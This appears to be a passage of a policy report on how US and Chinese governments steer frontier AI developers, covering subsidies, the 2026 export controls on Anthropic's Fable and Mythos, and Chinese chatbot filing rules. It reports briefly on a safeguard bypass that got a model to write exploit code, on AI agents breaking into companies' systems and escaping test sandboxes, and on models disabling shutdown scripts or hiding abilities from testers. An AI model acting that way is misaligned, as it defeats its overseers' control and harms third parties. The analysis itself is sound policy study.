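Contracts give officials a good way to check whether a model is safe. Like any buyer, an agency can insist on testing a product before paying for it, and it needs no new law to do so. If the agency publishes its results, hospitals and banks may also avoid a model it rejected, which would make the contract worth more to the developer than its price.

Subsidies can carry strict conditions. Under the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, a company that takes a grant to build an American chip factory must not substantially expand its advanced chip production in China for ten years, and the government can reclaim the whole grant if it does. Officials can enforce this because a new factory is hard to hide. But these grants go to chip makers, which have little control over how carefully their customers train models. Tax credits are even less useful, because every company that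 meets the terms is entitled to them. Officials cannot refuse a credit to a careless developer unless Congress writes a safety condition into the tax code.

Developers can replace subsidies with investors' money more easily than they can replace electricity and land. In January 2025 President Joe Biden ordered agencies to lease federal land for AI data centres, on terms that covered security and the evaluation of national-security risks from models developed there. President Trump revoked the order that July. A government has most of its leverage before construction, because it is unlikely to close a finished data centre over one missed test. It could keep more leverage by supplying power in stages or making the lease renewable, but a developer can still build in a state or country with less demanding terms.

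### When cheaper compute makes AI less safe

Government support without conditions can increase the danger even when it goes to a careful company. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models a race in which developers buy compute and divide it between performance and safety. Better performance raises a developer's chance of winning. Safety work lowers the chance of a disaster, which would cancel the winner's prize and impose a loss on every developer.

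Let K be the compute that a developer spends on performance and S the compute that it spends on safety. Then

performance = B × K^β

safety = A × S^α ÷ performance^θ

Safety here means the odds that the developer does not cause a disaster, so a value of 4 means odds of 4 to 1, or an 80% chance of avoiding one. A and B measure how productive the two kinds of work are, and α and β measure how quickly their results grow with more compute. The most important number is θ, which measures how much harder a system becomes to keep safe as its performance improves.

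A government might hope to make developers more careful by taxing compute. In the model, when the developers are identical, dearer compute raises safety only if θ is greater than α/β. The reason is that if a developer multiplies both K and S by a factor c, its safety changes by a factor of

c^(α − θβ)

Suppose α and β are both 0.5, the odds start at 4 to 1, and a higher price makes the developer halve both kinds of spending.

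| θ | New odds of no disaster | New chance of no disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.4 to 1 | 77% |
| 1 | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 2 | 5.7 to 1 | 85% |

Jensen and colleagues found the same threshold even in the full model, where developers can also change how they divide their spending. A government that taxed compute would therefore need a rough estimate of θ for frontier models, and there is no accepted way to measure it. They cite a 2022 finding that language models became more helpful and more harmless at similar rates as they grew, which would favour cheap compute. But that finding is a poor guide to whether safeguards will hold on a model that can break into computer networks.

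The government could instead subsidise one developer. If the subsidy is large enough, rivals can no longer compete and the favoured developer can afford to spend heavily on safety, so the chance of a disaster falls towards zero. This result assumes the prize for winning is fixed. A real developer earns more from a better model even when it has no close rival, and Jensen and colleagues accept that the result would not strictly hold in that case. The policy would also leave the government dependent on a single company, and so reluctant to punish it.

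Smaller subsidies can backfire. Suppose two developers differ only in how bad they think a disaster would be, and the government halves the price of compute for the more careful one. The less careful developer falls behind and cuts safety to catch up, and the careful one may not be able to offset the cut. If the government subsidises the less careful developer instead, it is under less pressure and can spend more on safety, while the careful developer will not cut much. In one of the paper's examples, the careful developer thinks a disaster would be twice as bad as the other does, and subsidising the less careful developer is safer at every value of θ shown. In another example, with safety work ten times as productive and performance work half as productive, the careful developer is the better one to subsidise when θ is high.

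A developer may also be careful because it believes that safety is hard to achieve. The subsidy should go to that developer if its rival is far more optimistic, but subsidising it often lowers safety if their beliefs differ only somewhat. The advice to subsidise a much more careful developer assumes that only the winner of the race can cause a disaster. The hacks of 2026 make that doubtful, since they involved several developers' AI models while the race was still going on. If every developer can cause a disaster, helping the much more careful one is no longer guaranteed to be better in the theoretical model.

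When θ is fairly high, a subsidy does more good if it goes to the more skilled developer, who gets more performance from the same compute, because a secure lead reduces the pressure to cut corners. When θ is higher still, the safest policy in the paper's main example is to subsidise nobody.

Jensen and colleagues reached these results by solving the model for many sets of numbers, so the results are patterns that have not been proved to hold in general. The model assumes that each developer chooses once, knows its rivals' costs and beliefs, and cannot leave the race. It also attaches no conditions to the subsidy. The paper suggests that later research could study contracts in which developers commit to a level of safety in exchange for cheap compute. Such a contract would stop a developer from spending the whole discount on performance, although a rival without one could still neglect safety.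 Offering the same terms to every leading developer would reduce that risk.

### The withdrawal of Fable and Mythos

On 2 June 2026 President Trump issued an executive order that set up voluntary government access to frontier models before release. The order explicitly ruled out compulsory licensing, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026). Ten days later the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreigner could use its two newest models.

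Anthropic had released both models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on 9 June. They were versions of the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was for the public, while Mythos had fewer and was only for a small group of partners working on cyber defence.

On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, warned the White House that people could get around Fable's safeguards. Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, was responding to the administration's request for feedback, according to a person familiar with Amazon's discussions. *The whirlwind 24 hours that led to export controls on Anthropic* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) reconstructs what followed, mostly from unnamed officials. On 12 June senior officials held three calls with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and pressed the company to withdraw Fable voluntarily. Amodei argued that the method for getting around the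 safeguards was narrow and did not open up the model's dangerous abilities in general.

Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 that afternoon. Its restrictions covered foreigners anywhere, including those in the United States and among Anthropic's own employees. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to a Bloomberg story carried by News Times (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to tell which users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone. Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that a narrow flaw should not force the recall of a model available to hundreds of millions of people.

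The two sides disagreed about how dangerous the flaw was. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon's researchers got Fable to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic says that several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and that all eight models it tried could write the same code. A White House official told Cai and Haslett that the administration had consulted the National Security Agency about Amazon's findings and felt it had "proof".

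The government may have had another reason. Albergotti (2026), in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, cites one unnamed person who said officials also suspected that a China-linked group had used Mythos. If so, Anthropic's comparison with weaker models would not fully address their concern, because Mythos lacked many of Fable's safeguards.

Jeffrey Kessler heads the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the Commerce Department. At a congressional hearing in July, he said the order rested on the government's evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026). When asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said such assessments were the job of the department's AI testing centre. The government did not publish an evaluation with the order, so outsiders could not judge whether the flaw justified it.

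Officials and Anthropic then negotiated every day. On 26 June Lutnick let a list of approved organisations use Mythos again and wrote that appropriate safeguards were in place, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that it says blocks Amazon's method in over 99% of cases, though the filter also stops harmless requests more often.

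Anthropic also agreed to work with the government on standards and releases for later models and to report malicious activity, according to a letter from Lutnick seen by Reuters and quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic says it also promised government testers early access, staff to work alongside them and computing power for their research.

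Anthropic also reports that the testing centre's researchers examined both the old and the new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. If that judgment applied to the old safeguards, the case for switching the models off looks weaker. But Anthropic is the only source for the researchers' conclusions, and it needed the government's goodwill when it published them.

### Speed and presidential regulation

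The government acted three days after the release, while the European Commission had not opened formal proceedings five months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. If Fable had been as dangerous as officials feared, waiting that long could have been disastrous.

The Commerce Department acted this quickly by using an "is-informed" letter, which lets it privately tell a company that a particular export needs a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that the department has often sent such letters to stop chip makers from supplying particular customers, but had never sent one this broad. Kessler told Congress that the letters do not need sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications.

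It is uncertain whether the law allows such a letter. House members asked whether the department had followed the consultation and public notice rules for controlling a new technology (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). Another question, raised in an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog, is whether a company "exports" anything when its model responds to a foreigner. Anthropic complied and negotiated, which left both questions unsettled.

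Meyer and Sitaraman (2025), in *Presidential Regulation*, describe how presidents increasingly impose economic rules directly, without going through Congress or the usual agency procedures. A president can do this quickly because Congress has delegated some broad powers directly to the president, courts defer to presidents on national security, and fewer internal procedures apply. The two law professors consider the results less transparent, less accountable and less stable than statutes or ordinary agency rules. They say the method appeals because Congress is often deadlocked and courts have become more willing to strike down ambitious agency rules.

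Ramzanali and Lenhart apply this criticism to the June order. The criticism doesn't fit exactly, because Lutnick's department used its own powers, and *Presidential Regulation* treats a president directing an agency as a separate practice. The weaknesses are still much the same. The letter was secret until Bloomberg published it on 16 June. Lutnick gave no standard that Anthropic or any other developer could have met in advance. In about six weeks the administration delayed an order on voluntary reporting, issued a weaker one that barred compulsory licences, imposed a licence on one company and then lifted it.

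Such instability weakens deterrence, because developers cannot weigh the consequences of breaking a rule they haven't been told about. After June, developers may be safest staying on good terms with the White House, which costs less than better safeguards but does not protect anyone from cyberattacks. They may also become less willing to let partners look for flaws in their models if one report can get a product taken off the market. In his review of Meyer and Sitaraman, *The What, When, How, and Why of Presidential Regulation* (2025), Murphy suggests more broadly that democracies should be careful about letting a president choose which domestic groups to favour.

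Other developers soon felt the pressure. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that OpenAI at first limited GPT-5.6 to a small number of approved partners at the White House's request. OpenAI's Sam Altman supported extensive safety testing but disliked the government "picking the customers", according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. Kessler told Congress that companies now knew BIS could limit the spread of their models if they did not follow the voluntary route. Developers are therefore likely to cooperate more, but the order that created the voluntary route gave officials no power to compel them.

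Foreign customers also learned that they could lose an American model overnight. After weeks of negotiation, Anthropic had offered the EU access to Mythos in early June, but the EU lost it days later (Chatham House, *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals*, 2026). Dean Ball, who had advised the Trump administration on AI, told Axios that the order showed officials no longer cared about the strategy behind their own AI export programme (*Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls*, 2026). By late June, AI executives who had backed Trump's promise of deregulation were asking for formal rules (The Next Web, *Silicon Valley backed Trump to kill AI regulation*, 2026).

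Congress could keep most of the speed and remove some of the arbitrariness. A statute could let officials suspend a model at once, but end the suspension after two weeks unless they gave their reasons and a judge agreed. Anthropic, which has faced such an order, supported the principle in its June statement, saying that the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a fair and transparent statutory process.

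### The limits of chip controls

BIS also decides which foreign buyers may have advanced American chips. This controls who can train a large model but does little to control how carefully they do it. The bureau could make secure storage of model weights or regular safety tests a condition of a licence. But it would then have to check data centres worldwide, and it already struggles to find out where the chips go.

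In 2026 BIS asked Congress for $301 million for enforcement, up from $122 million. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that it had broken up a smuggling network that had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips, more than the bureau's $122 million enforcement budget.

Researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. At an assumed price of $25,000 each, 140,000 chips would be worth $3.5 billion, over 20 times as much as the network's trade. The wide range suggests that people outside the trade can see little of it. The researchers also noted that the bureau had one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australia, a region that smugglers use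 as a route to China.

A larger budget would pay for more officers, but it would not make the government more willing to enforce the rules. BIS last added a name to its export blacklist in October 2025. By July 2026 the pause was its longest since 2008, according to a Center for Strategic and International Studies count cited by S&P Global. Adding a known smuggler to a list takes far less work than finding one, and the United States had agreed a trade truce with China in autumn 2025, so the pause looks more like deliberate restraint than a shortage of staff. At the July hearing, Republican congressman Keith Self asked whether Congress should examine the bureau's policies before giving it more money to enforce them.

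Even perfect chip controls would not have affected Fable's release. Anthropic is an American company and needed no chip licence to release it, so the government had to stretch export law to cover the company's models.

### How the same tools can work against safety

Governments can also give support without asking for anything in return. After Trump revoked the order on federal land, for example, agencies could still offer sites for data centres but no longer had to ask for the evaluations. The AI Now Institute has criticised AI industrial policy, arguing that public money tends to strengthen the largest technology companies unless governments attach conditions that serve the public.

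In August 2025 the US government converted $8.9 billion of promised support for the chip maker Intel, most of it CHIPS Act grants, into a stake of about 10% in the company. As part of the deal, it gave up its right to reclaim grants it had already paid. The government may profit from the shares, but it now also loses money if its actions hurt Intel. A similar stake in a frontier developer would give the finance ministry a reason to want the next model released on time.

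Nelson (2026) argues in *The mirage of AI deregulation* that the Trump administration, which describes its approach as deregulation, still steers the industry through tools such as investments in private firms, immigration controls and research funding, with more executive discretion and less public accountability. Officials can use this discretion in ways that help or harm safety, depending on their aims at the time.

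The Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic shows how a customer can press a company to drop its own limits. In February 2026 the department labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" to national security, the first time it had done this to an American company. The digital-rights group EFF, which filed a brief on Anthropic's side, says the department was retaliating because Anthropic had publicly refused to let it use the company's models for fully autonomous weapons and for spying on Americans. EFF estimates the sanctions would have cost Anthropic hundreds of millions of dollars. A court issued a preliminary injunction against them, which is not a final ruling on the department's motives. The two sides were still in court in July.

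The department has a reasonable case for deciding how it uses what it buys. Elected governments, not companies, answer for military decisions, and a department that dislikes a supplier's terms can buy elsewhere. But a supply-chain label goes further than ending a contract, because it also discourages the department's other suppliers from using the product. Some officials kept dealing with Anthropic during the dispute. In April the White House chief of staff met Amodei to discuss it, according to Axios' *Bessent and Wiles met Anthropic's Amodei in sign of thaw* (2026), and Chatham House cites reports that Anthropic's engineers were helping the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, use Mythos against foreign adversaries.

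Other developers can see what Anthropic nearly lost by refusing. Contracts that required safety tests would encourage companies to be careful, but the threat of a label like this one gives them a reason to give in. Legislators could make such threats harder to use by requiring agencies to publish the safety terms of their AI contracts and barring them from punishing a supplier for limits it disclosed before the sale.

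## China's direction and regulation of its AI companies

The US government had to stretch its export law to make Anthropic withdraw two models. The Chinese government has many more ways to pressure an AI company. It helps finance the industry, buys its products, influences which chips it uses and decides which chatbots companies may release to the public. It has used these powers to build up the industry and control what chatbots write, but it has few binding rules on models that could cause a catastrophe.

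### How the state directs the industry

Zhang (2024), in *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, describes the Chinese government as a policymaker, investor, supplier and customer in AI as well as a regulator. Facial recognition companies, for example, owe much of their rise to government contracts that gave them access to huge collections of official data.

China created a national chip fund in May 2024 with 344 billion yuan (about $48 billion) of registered capital, and a separate AI fund followed in January 2025 with 60 billion yuan. Investors put about 250 billion yuan into Chinese AI in the first half of 2026, 82% more than in all of 2025, according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】中國生成式人工智能用戶規模突破7億人，普及率超50%* (2026). That total does not separate public from private money, so it does not show how much developers depend on the state.

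China's computing capacity for AI reached 2,185 exaflops in June 2026, up 177% in a year, according to UDN's *從「嘗鮮」漸變日常幫手 陸生成式AI用戶突破7億人* (2026). (One exaflop is a billion billion operations per second.) A cluster of 100,000 AI chips built entirely with Chinese technology is now running. Some cities give developers vouchers towards renting computing power, and Shanghai announced 600 million yuan of these in July 2025.

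Officials also steer companies towards Chinese chips. In September 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, reportedly told companies including ByteDance and Alibaba to stop buying a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. Because the CAC decides whether these companies' chatbots may launch, they had good reason to comply.

The Communist Party has a presence inside companies too. Its rules call for a party branch wherever at least three party members work. In 2021 a state-backed fund bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and gained one of three board seats. These arrangements give officials a way to learn about a company's plans and object to them, but outsiders rarely find out when officials do so.

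In some respects this is more leverage than South Korea had over its exporters, since Korean officials did not sit on company boards as a matter of policy. But the Chinese government has mostly asked for more models, more domestic chips and wider use of AI. Officials would have to make their support conditional on safety for it to work as Korean credit did.

### What a company must do before launching a chatbot

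China's interim rules on generative AI, which took effect in August 2023, cover services that produce text, images or other content for the public in mainland China. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must complete a security assessment and file with the authorities before launch. Zhang wrote in 2024 that no other country required a licence of this kind.

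*What is China's AIGC Filing?* (Sabio, 2026) distinguishes model filing from app registration. A company must file a model if it offers its own or runs its own modified copy of someone else's. If its app just calls a model that has already passed filing, the company only has to register the app. Internal research and tools for a company's own employees generally need neither.

The company applies through its local cyberspace office. It submits its security assessment along with material such as its test questions, its list of blocked words and a description of its training data. The local office reviews the model first, and the national CAC completes the filing. Local offices handle app registrations themselves.

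A standard issued in February 2024 by TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, describes the tests. It lists 31 risks, including threats to the political system, discrimination, infringement of privacy and theft of trade secrets. A company needs at least 2,000 test questions on these risks. Testers draw at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should not answer. It may refuse no more than 5% of a sample of harmless questions, so a developer cannot pass by making it refuse everything.

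By 31 October 2026 the authorities had accepted 1,245 generative AI services and registered 955 apps, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Cui (2025) gives a figure of 64 services for December 2023. These are not counts of separate models or companies, as ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026) points out. The notice omits the number of rejected applications, so the growth could mean that the review is efficient or that it is easy to pass.

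The requirement also applies to powerful foreign companies. In July 2026, Apple completed its filing for Apple Intelligence and Samsung completed one for its own service, according to the Global Times' *Apple Intelligence completes registration for mobile generative AI services in China*. Apple plans to use Alibaba's Qwen model for some functions in China.

### What happens to violators

Every app must display the name and filing number of the model it uses, which makes an unfiled service easy to spot. The CAC may take such a service down, particularly if it has many users or produces illegal content, according to Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026). App stores must also check that services comply before listing them. The founder of the companion app Alien Chat faced criminal prosecution over pornographic content its AI generated.

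Much of the enforcement comes in campaigns. A national campaign in 2025 first targeted unfiled models, then the misuse of AI for rumours, pornography and impersonation. Mondaq's *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展* reports that platforms in Shanghai had blocked over 820,000 pieces of unlawful information and removed more than 2,700 AI agents by June. Penalties across the country mostly concerned content and missing filings. The Shanghai figures show that officials can get companies to act quickly, but not how many violations remained or whether companies relaxed once a campaign ended.

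China's incident guidance has the same emphasis. Under a TC260 guide from September 2025, providers should immediately report serious events that, for example, happen five times in 24 hours or affect more than 10,000 users. The guide's examples include large data leaks and grave violations of "core socialist values". An agent that escaped from a company's test environment might affect no users, so the company could argue that the guide did not require a report. If the agent broke into another business, China's general rules on cybersecurity incidents might apply instead.

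### The July 2026 rules on human-like services

On 15 July 2026 China began enforcing rules on AI services that offer continuous emotional interaction, such as virtual companions. The rules ban virtual partners and virtual family members for minors and require a parent's consent for users under 14. According to Chambers, a companion service must also undergo a CAC security assessment once it reaches thresholds such as one million registered users.

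Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026) compares the final rules with the draft of December 2025. The draft covered all human-like AI, but the final rules exclude tutoring bots and productivity assistants. Officials also dropped a requirement that a human take over the conversation in emergencies, such as when a user is considering suicide. Providers must instead take "necessary intervention measures" and contact a guardian or emergency contact. But officials strengthened protections for children, for example by requiring separate modes for different age groups.

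Concordia, a Beijing-based AI safety group, thinks companies would have struggled to meet the dropped requirements at scale. That is a reasonable explanation for dropping them, since a service with millions of users would need a large staff to take over conversations at any hour. It also fits the view that Chinese regulators relax rules that would slow an industry they want to grow.

### Zhang's account of leniency and crackdown

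Angela Zhang has done the most to develop that view. Her book *High Wire* (2024) explains Chinese technology regulation with what Hendrix's *How China Regulates Tech* (2024) calls a "dynamic pyramid model", in which senior leaders are at the top, regulators in the middle and companies at the bottom. While the leaders want growth, regulators have little to gain by confronting successful companies, and news of the harm companies cause reaches the top slowly. Once the leaders become alarmed, agencies compete to show that they are acting. Their enforcement then goes too far and frightens investors, and the leaders call for leniency again.

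The crackdown on technology companies from 2020 to 2022 fits this pattern. Officials halted the share sale of Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, in November 2020. In April 2021 they fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan, or 4% of its domestic sales in 2019. Zhang notes that Chinese regulators moved far faster than American or European ones, but that their erratic actions deterred investment in consumer technology. By 2023 the economy was weak and the government was trying to restore confidence.

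Zhang argues that AI companies have benefited from the lenient part of this cycle. The government has invested in AI and uses it for surveillance, so strict rules would also hurt its own interests. American chip controls gave it another reason to protect its developers. She also thought that harms such as job losses and discrimination had not yet become serious threats to political stability. In her view, the AI rules offered the Chinese public little protection and mainly showed companies and local governments that the leadership supported the industry.

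Her argument explains why China regulates some things strictly. She says the government made its early AI rules mainly because it feared losing control over public discussion, and companies do face the most detailed tests on content. Her argument explains the new child protections less well, because virtual partners for teenagers hardly threaten the Party's hold on power. Leaders can evidently want strict rules for other reasons, including public concern.

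Zhang wrote before AI agents broke into other companies' systems in 2026, so her judgment that AI did not threaten stability may be out of date. Under Zhang's model, if China's leaders decided that AI did threaten stability, regulators would probably act suddenly and severely, as they did with coal mines after the Liushenyu explosion. But leading Chinese developers publish the weights of their AI models, so a sudden suspension could come too late to stop a dangerous model from spreading.

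### Growing attention to catastrophic risk

Chinese officials have paid increasing attention to loss of control, in which an AI system acts in ways that people cannot stop. TC260's first safety framework, in 2024, mentioned that AI might develop self-awareness beyond human control, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, written for the Carnegie Endowment, Sheehan and Singer (2025) saw growing concern in the framework's second version about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models.

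The third version, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), is more specific. It describes models that disable their own shutdown scripts, hide their abilities from testers or break out of a test environment to attack real systems. It warns that AI may be starting to improve itself. It accepts that users can remove the safeguards from open models, and that developers cannot then repair every copy. Yet it calls innovation and development the "first priority", and for catastrophic risk it proposes research into shared principles.

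Senior officials have also raised the risk of losing control of AI. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a collection of statements, quotes President Xi Jinping's call in July to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". In September a senior CAC official, Wang Lihong, urged vigilance over models that escape test environments and attack outside systems, according to The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026).

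Some of this concern is about foreign models. The state security minister warned that month that advanced American models could threaten China's critical infrastructure. Such a threat is a reason for China to improve its cyber defences, but not necessarily to restrain its own developers.

Under guidelines from May 2026, developers of AI agents should get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour, and users should keep the final decision. The Standard reports that officials have also begun drafting a mandatory national standard on agent safety. Concordia's founder, Brian Tse, said it would be the first of its kind in the world. If it sets tests that an agent must pass, it could give China a binding rule on at least part of the problem.

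The closest existing duty comes from ethics rules issued in April 2026. Universities, research institutes and companies must have an ethics committee review AI projects before they start. Some projects, including work on highly autonomous decision systems, also need an expert review organised by the authorities, according to CnTechPost's *China tightens AI oversight with new ethics review and service rules* (2026). The rules cover research that the chatbot filing leaves out. But a project can skip the expert review if regulators in its field have already approved it, and officials were still working out the review standards when the rules were issued.

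None of these documents requires a developer to prove before release that its model cannot help someone make a biological weapon. A revised cybersecurity law now mentions AI, but The Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* says the provision sets no detailed duties. China's legislature put an AI law in its work plans for 2025 and 2026 but has not published an official draft. In April, two articles in state media argued against a comprehensive law, partly because it would be too rigid for such a fast-changing technology.

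Seventeen Chinese companies have also made voluntary safety commitments, according to Xu (2026) in *Experts examine AI's potential risks*. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reports that DeepSeek, one of the best-known developers, was missing from a second round of commitments. It also reports that none of the Chinese companies that signed a separate international pledge in Seoul had fulfilled it, though companies elsewhere had a mixed record.

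Concordia AI's reports are the best regular source in English on these developments. Concordia belongs to TC260's working group on AI safety, which helps it understand the standards but gives it a stake in their success. Still, some of the evidence it reports is discouraging. *AI Safety in China #24* reports that a state-affiliated think tank ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term. That ranking predates the hacks of summer 2026, so officials may have revised it.

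### Whether dependent regulators can restrain favoured companies

The CAC has no independence from China's leaders. It shares its staff and offices with the secretariat of a Party commission that Xi chairs. It may still be able to restrain a company the leadership values. Regulators fined Alibaba when it was among the country's most admired companies, and Chinese airlines became safer under a regulator that answered to the government.

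A dependent regulator can be very strong when its superiors support it. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) doesn't have to fear, as an American agency might, that Alibaba will persuade a court or legislature to overrule it. But it cannot protect an unwelcome finding from its superiors. If a test showed that the country's best model was dangerous just as the leadership was celebrating that model, the CAC would have no legal protection for insisting on a delay. Officials who expected this might choose not to run the test.

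Local offices have a further conflict of interest, because the filings that serve as safety checks for the CAC are also marks of economic success for their cities. Beijing Daily's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide*, for example, presents the city's lead in registered models, 201 at the time, as a foundation for its digital economy. This problem is limited for models, because the CAC also reviews them. It is more serious for apps, which local offices can register without national approval, as they did for 224 apps in September and October 2026.

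The claim is therefore too broad. Regulators without independence can restrain favoured companies when senior officials want them to, though probably not when those officials object. China's record on dangerous AI abilities does not yet test this limit directly, because in no public case has the CAC tried and failed to stop a major model over such abilities.

### Controlling content and judging dangerous abilities

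China's success in enforcing content rules is weak evidence that it could enforce a rule on biological weapons or loss of control. The table compares the two kinds of rule at each of the six enforcement steps.

| Step | Content of public chatbots | Catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Binding rules since August 2023 | Mostly frameworks and guidelines; an agent standard in draft |
| Access | Filing before launch; officials can use the service | Ethics review of some research; little public detail |
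| Assessment | Question lists with pass marks | Tests by several institutes, without a public pass mark for release |
| Decision | The CAC completes a filing or withholds it | No published procedure for refusing a model on these grounds |
| Sanction | Takedowns, summonses and prosecutions | No public case |
| Persistence | Repeated campaigns and displayed filing numbers | New framework each year since 2024 |

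Officials can tell whether an AI model's answer is politically forbidden by reading it, and hundreds of millions of users may see the same mistake. They need biologists to judge whether instructions for growing a virus would work. An agent that behaves differently when it recognises a test is even harder to assess.

The pass marks for content would also be too lenient for weapons, because a regulator can tolerate a few embarrassing sentences in a public chatbot, but one correct answer might be all that an attacker needs. If a model refuses 95% of requests for a crucial step in making a weapon, and each differently worded attempt is independent, someone who tries 20 times has a 64% chance of getting at least one answer (1 − 0.95^20).

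China has people who can run harder tests. The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory has worked with Concordia on a framework for frontier risks and published evaluations. The same think tank that ranked loss of control fairly low found that most of the coding models it tested lacked adequate safeguards against use in cyberattacks. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that a government research academy is inviting companies to register for safety assessments. Companies can decline, so the least careful ones may never take part.

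The government would have to connect these testers to an agency that can block a release. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes overlapping mandates among the agencies involved in frontier AI, which could make it unclear who should act on a bad result. Political aims could also distort the tests. The China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) warns that the Party's idea of safety includes controls that freer societies would consider unsafe. If an evaluation gives one overall safety score, a model could rate higher by censoring more while remaining just as useful for hacking.

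### What outsiders cannot observe

Chinese regulators often give instructions privately. An official may tell a developer to delay a model or fix a safeguard without either of them ever disclosing it. Officials may therefore be acting on dangerous models even when there are no public penalties. The lack of penalties could also mean that nobody has looked, or that officials found a problem and let the release go ahead, which would be forbearance in Holland's sense.

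Outsiders cannot see the security assessments that companies submit, or learn which models leading developers use internally before launch. They can test the models whose weights Chinese companies publish. In one such test in August 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 got around the restrictions of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute, according to researchers cited by The Standard. The institute cannot make Moonshot fix the fault, and the finding does not show whether Chinese officials already knew about it.

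The planned standard on agents would make China's intentions easier to judge if officials publish the tests and the number of agents that fail, because outsiders could then repeat some of the tests on open models and compare the results. A growing list of approved agents, which is all that officials publish for chatbots, would do little to show observers abroad whether the regime is strict or lenient.
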